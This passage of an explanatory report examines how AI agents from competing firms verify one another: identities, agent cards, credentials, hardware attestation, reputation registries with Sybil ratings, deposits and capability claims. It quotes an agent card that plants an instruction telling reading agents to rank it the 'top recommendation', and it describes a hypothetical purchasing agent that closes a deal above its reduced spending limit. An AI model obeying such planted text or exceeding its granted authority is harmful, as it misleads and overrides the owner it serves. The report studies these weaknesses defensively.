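The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and put one programmer in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change anyone's code. The written requirements alone didn't lead the agents to test more, but they seemed to make individual decisions more cautious. Making the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat.

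The four purchasing agents could fail in the same way if each checked its own firm's order and none checked whether the truck could carry all four orders. If the agents all worked for one company, its owner could put one of them in charge of the total. Because they work for four competing firms, that agent would also need permission to change the other firms' orders.

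## Identity, credentials and reputation in working systems

In most of the experiments above, agents knew which partner they were playing and the records were accurate. Outside a laboratory, someone has to build the systems that identify agents and keep accurate records, and others will try to cheat those systems. Suppose A finds an unfamiliar cement supplier, represented by an agent E, in an online directory. A can ask E for a signature, a credential, evidence of the software it is running, a record of past work and a deposit.

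### A signed identity

E can start by proving that it controls an identifier. This can be a decentralised identifier, a format standardised by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) that needs no central issuer. A looks up the identifier's public key and sends E a fresh random number, which E signs with the matching private key. If the signature is valid, A knows that it is talking to whoever holds that key, and can recognise the same holder later. But E may have just created the identifier, along with a thousand others.

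Agents can also sign descriptions of themselves. In Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google released in April 2025, an agent publishes a card listing its skills, and other agents read the card before deciding whether to give that agent a task. Signing the card is optional. A signature proves who published the card and that nobody has altered it, but not that its claims are true.

Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026, *We Have All the Cards*) looked for agent cards at the standard address on 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid ones. Their search would have missed agents in private directories, but it suggests that few firms yet advertise agents to strangers this way. Two people read every card, without testing the agents, and judged 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. One card contained a claim of 94.7% accuracy and an instruction that its agent "should be the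 top recommendation" for certain requests.

A could have a language model screen the cards, but the choice of model matters. GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards and wrongly flagged 14 benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but wrongly flagged 129 benign ones, so a buyer using it would turn away nearly half the honest agents.

### A credential from an issuer

A verifiable credential, another W3C standard, is a statement about E that a third party has signed. For example, a trade body might confirm that E's firm has a haulage licence. A can check the signature without contacting the trade body. A valid signature establishes that the trade body made the statement about the holder of E's key, but not that it checked the licence carefully or that a licensed haulier will deliver on Thursday.

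Credential formats are mature, but Reid and colleagues find no widely trusted issuer of credentials for agents. They compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free, automated certificates. Nobody has both the standing and the funding to do the same for agents. Even a successful equivalent might do little to establish trust, because a basic web certificate confirms only that someone controls a domain name, which a fraudster can also do.

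Issuers also struggle to withdraw a credential, since they don't know everyone who might rely on it. They can make credentials expire quickly, but an agent that runs for months then has to keep renewing them. An agent's spending authority can go out of date in the same way. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical purchasing agent that checks its $20,000 limit once, at the start of a negotiation lasting several days. Its owner cuts the limit to $10,000 partway through, and the agent closes a deal above the new limit.

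### Attestation of the software

Attestation lets A check which program E's machine has loaded. It relies on a chip with a secret key that the manufacturer vouches for.

1. When the program loads, the chip computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character.
2. A sends a fresh random number, so that E can't replay an old answer.
3. The chip signs the number together with the fingerprint.
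4. A checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and compares the fingerprint with that of a program it has already examined.

If everything matches, A knows that a genuine chip loaded exactly that program. Two agents that cooperate by reading each other's code need this assurance.

Knowing which program E runs is less useful when nobody can predict what the program will do. If the fingerprint covers a language model's weights, A can tell that E's owner hasn't swapped the model since A last tested it, but A can't read E's goals from the weights. If E's program sends its questions to a model on another company's servers, the fingerprint covers only that program, not the model.

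The check also assumes that E's owner can't get the key out of the chip. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2025) extracted attestation keys from current server hardware with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Anyone with such a key can forge the chip's answers. The attack requires physical access to the machine. This requirement protects a firm from outsiders, but it doesn't protect A from E's owner, who has that access.

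### A public record of past work

Online marketplaces have the longest experience of helping strangers judge one another by their records. In *The Value of Reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) had an established seller offer matched batches of vintage postcards under his usual name and under new names. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more for the batches under the established name. Because the same man sold both, the difference reflected the new names' lack of a record, not worse service. One or two negative comments on a new seller's record had no detectable further effect. The experiment covers one seller and one kind of goods, but it shows that a record can be worth money, which gives sellers a reason to keep it clean or to fake it.

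Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, found signs of fake reviews by comparing two travel sites. Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked through it, while anyone could post on TripAdvisor. Independent hotels had relatively more five-star reviews on TripAdvisor, and neighbouring hotels had relatively more bad ones. This suggests that requiring a purchase discourages some fake reviews, although the comparison can't identify individual fakes.

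Requiring reviewers to buy the product doesn't stop a seller from faking reviews if the seller is willing to pay for the purchases. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) followed Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers on Facebook and refunded their purchases. Ratings and sales rose during the recruitment. Afterwards, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews increased, so real customers eventually corrected the ratings, but only after some of them had bought the product.

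ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for public registries of AI agents on blockchains, which are shared ledgers maintained by many computers. It went live on Ethereum in January 2026. One registry lists identities, another collects ratings, and a third is meant to hold independent checks of agents' work. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the first few months of activity on three blockchains, up to 13 May.

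| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Accounts that gave ratings | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rating accounts flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing the flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of giving a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

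Most registered agents are placeholders. The ratings are also of little use, because an account can rate an agent it has never dealt with. On each chain, at least 98.7% of ratings had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. Owners can't rate an agent from the account that owns it, but they can from a new account. Among agents with ratings that appeared to use a 0 to 100 scale, the median agent needed one more perfect rating to reach an average of 90.

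An attacker can ruin a good record just as cheaply, because the software accepts enormous numbers as ratings. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Discarding extreme values, as in the procedure for approximate agreement, would block this attack, but it wouldn't help on Base, where flagged accounts gave 92.6% of the ratings.

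Xiong and colleagues flagged accounts that had received their first money from the same source. This method may also flag unrelated people who opened their accounts through the same exchange, so the true share of Sybils could be lower. Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings raised the average by a median of 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by a median of 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Some of the flagged activity looks more like software rating agents in bulk than like owners promoting their own agents.

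The standard's designers warn against averaging every rating and leave the filtering to other services. But Xiong and colleagues found that the reviewer-reputation systems that such filtering depends on did not yet exist. The registry for independent checks was not in use on any of the three chains, and *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) describes it as not yet meaningfully populated. An ERC-8004 identity is also a token that its owner can sell, so A could find a long, genuine record that the previous holder of E's identity earned.

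Requiring proof of payment would make fake ratings more expensive, but an owner with several accounts could pay itself and lose only the fees. *AgentValve* (2026) proposes limiting how much trust can flow from honest agents to any group of accounts. If honest firms vouch for a group up to a total of $10, the group gets at most $10 of trust, however many accounts it creates. The honest firms still have to decide whom to vouch for.

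### A deposit it can lose

E could also put down a deposit that it would lose if it cheated. Blockchains, the longest-running case of agreement among strangers, depend on costs of this kind. They tie each participant's influence to a scarce resource rather than to the number of identities it controls.

Bitcoin, which started in 2009, uses proof of work. Participants gather recent payments into a block and search for a number that gives the block a hash below a set target. Finding one takes a huge number of guesses, while checking it takes a single calculation. Each block includes the previous block's hash, and participants accept the chain that took the most work. Someone who creates a thousand identities on one computer can make no more guesses than they could with one. Bitcoin therefore assumes that honest agents control most of the computing power, rather than that most agents are honest.

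The resulting agreement is never quite final. Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, calculated in *Bitcoin* (2008) that an attacker with 10% of the computing power has about a 0.02% chance of replacing a payment once six more blocks follow it. An attacker with a majority will eventually succeed, as attackers did several times in August 2020 on Ethereum Classic, a much smaller blockchain.

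In proof of stake, participants lock up money and their votes count in proportion to it. Ethereum, which switched to this system in September 2022, calls these participants validators. A block becomes final once a group of validators holding two-thirds of the deposits has backed it. Any two such groups share members holding at least a third of the deposits, so if two conflicting blocks both became final, signatures would prove which validators had backed both.

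Under slashing, the protocol uses that proof to destroy part of the deposit of any validator that signs conflicting votes. The main penalty, as a fraction of the validator's deposit, is about three times the share of all deposits slashed in the surrounding weeks, so validators lose more in a coordinated attack than in an isolated accident. If validators holding 1% of all deposits break the rule in that period, each loses about 3% of its deposit. If validators holding a third do so, each loses its whole deposit.

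So far, slashing has mostly penalized accidents. In February 2021, for example, 75 validators belonging to the company Staked lost money because its own systems had signed conflicting messages. Deliberate attacks may be rare because slashing deters them, or because few people have wanted to attack.

Shared software has caused larger failures than dishonest validators have. In May 2023, Ethereum twice stopped finalizing blocks, once for about 25 minutes and once for over an hour, when two popular validator programs became overloaded, but validators running other programs kept adding blocks. In February 2024, Solana stopped entirely for about five hours because of a bug in the software that nearly all its validators ran.

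Using different programs is also risky because they may apply the rules differently. In March 2013, older versions of Bitcoin's software rejected a block that the newest version had accepted, and the network split in two for about six hours. Developers ended the split by persuading large participants to go back to the older version. This worked because the participants knew and trusted those few developers, even though Bitcoin was designed to work without trusted parties.

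A deposit is harder to use for cement deliveries. Conflicting signatures are themselves proof of a violation, but a late truck doesn't prove that E was at fault, so somebody has to decide whether it was. Like a contract payment, a deposit also won't deter a rival that would gain more than the deposit from a failed delivery.

### The market for lemons

None of these checks shows whether E is good at its job. Agents usually describe their own abilities, and Mittal (2026) argues in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* that this drives out reliable agents. The title comes from George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of the used-car market, where buyers can't recognise the bad cars, or lemons.

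Suppose a successful delivery is worth 10 to A. Half the suppliers succeed 95% of the time and half succeed 55% of the time, and all of them claim to be reliable. An order is worth 7.5 to A on average, so A will pay no supplier more than that. If reliability costs a supplier 3 per order, the supplier can stop paying for it and still receive 7.5. Once all the reliable suppliers have done this, an order is worth only 5.5 to A, which is then the most A should pay.

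The remedy is a costly signal, a check that costs an unreliable supplier more to pass than it would gain by passing. If A pays 9.5 to proven suppliers and 5.5 to others, a false claim gains 4. Suppose the check costs a reliable supplier 0.5 and an unreliable one 5. The reliable supplier keeps 6 after paying for maintenance and the check, which is more than the 5.5 paid to unproven suppliers. The unreliable one would keep only 4.5, so it doesn't take the check. Mittal writes this condition as c > g, where c is the cost of keeping up a false claim and g is the gain from it.

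To raise c, Mittal proposes adding three things to existing agent protocols:

- Agents would publish a success rate with the evidence behind it and an expiry date.
- Buyers or independent testers would give them tasks with known answers.
- A shared record would collect the results, and old evidence would lapse when an agent's model changed.

In Mittal's simulation, the share of suppliers investing in reliability fell from half to almost none without these measures, and settled at 58% with them. The simulation used invented reliability values and no language models, so it only illustrates the theory.

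The collapse depends on buyers having only suppliers' claims to judge by, whereas the eBay buyers had records and paid extra for them. Mittal's model also assumes that suppliers know how reliable they are, although Mittal is mainly concerned with agents that are wrong without realising it. A penalty for lying doesn't deter an agent that sincerely overrates itself, though a test can still expose the error.

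### One owner, a shared framework, an open network

The number of these checks A needs depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings. When one organisation owns every agent, trust rests on provenance, since the owner knows where each agent came from and can inspect or replace it. When several organisations join a shared framework, trust is mediated by rules they agree on, and the framework can supply common identities, logs and a way to settle disputes. In an open network, nobody vouches for strangers, so A can trust only the agents it has verified.

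The four building firms could put their agents under a shared framework, because they already share a depot. In Mastercard's system for card payments by agents, for example, the shop and the banks on both sides can each recognise that an agent made the purchase. If A finds E on the open internet, it has no such arrangement. Reid and colleagues suggest that a firm in that position either restrict what its agent can do or deal through whatever voluntary standards and infrastructure it trusts.

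Even partners with verified identities need to know when each other's tools fail. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (Sharma, Uttam and Kumar, 2026) describes a phone network in which one supplier discovers that its tool is giving bad advice and restricts it internally. Another supplier's agents keep using the tool because it still passes every identity and permission check. Sharma and colleagues, who work at Ericsson, propose a standard warning message. Five suppliers would each implement one standard instead of making ten separate agreements between pairs. They have tested the idea only in simulation.

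Official standards are at an early stage. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) reports that a Singapore government framework from January 2026 calls for each agent to have a verifiable identity and a record of who authorised its actions. The US standards agency, NIST, began an initiative on agent standards the next month. An associated concept paper notes that organisations commonly give agents generic accounts with no identity or accountability controls of their own.

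Judging by operators' own figures, agents already seem to trade a great deal without such standards. Kroehl quotes one marketplace's report of 69,000 bots and 165 million transactions worth $50 million in total, or about 30 cents each. Kroehl's own company, MolTrust, has run a system of decentralised identifiers and credentials since March 2026, but Kroehl reports that its registry holds only dozens of agents. The system's defences against fake identities have therefore not been seriously tested.

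### Checking the issuers

One objection is that these checks only move A's trust from E to the trade body, the chip manufacturer, the keeper of the ratings or the company that tested E, and E's owner might bribe any of them.

Mittal replies that testers should publish enough for anyone to repeat their work. Web security has a precedent in public logs of website certificates, which let outsiders notice when an issuer has granted one wrongly. A buyer that trusts no tester can still run its own tests, at greater cost. Moving trust to a tester can also help, as it can with a mediator, because many buyers can watch one tester. But Mittal concedes that a dishonest tester can profit until buyers notice the bad results, and that repeating a test doesn't reveal that the tester chose easy questions.

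Kroehl applies the same idea to whoever decides which agents may join a marketplace. The proposal combines five conditions, including a minimum number of independent participants and caps on any one participant's influence. Anyone could download the data and recompute whether the conditions hold, rather than rely on the operator's answer. The scheme is not yet in force across the network, and one organisation still runs the registry. Recomputing the result would reveal a calculation error, but not a participant the operator had left out of the data or a false entry it had accepted.

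Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, describe a similar limit of blockchains in general. A blockchain can preserve a record so that others would notice any change, but it can't establish whether an agent's reasoning was correct or the information it retrieved was true. Reid and colleagues make the same point about signed logs, where a signature commits the signer to an entry but doesn't prove that the event took place. E and a friendly haulier could both sign a record of a delivery that never happened. A would discover the fraud at its own building site, but other buyers would have to weigh A's complaint against two valid signatures.
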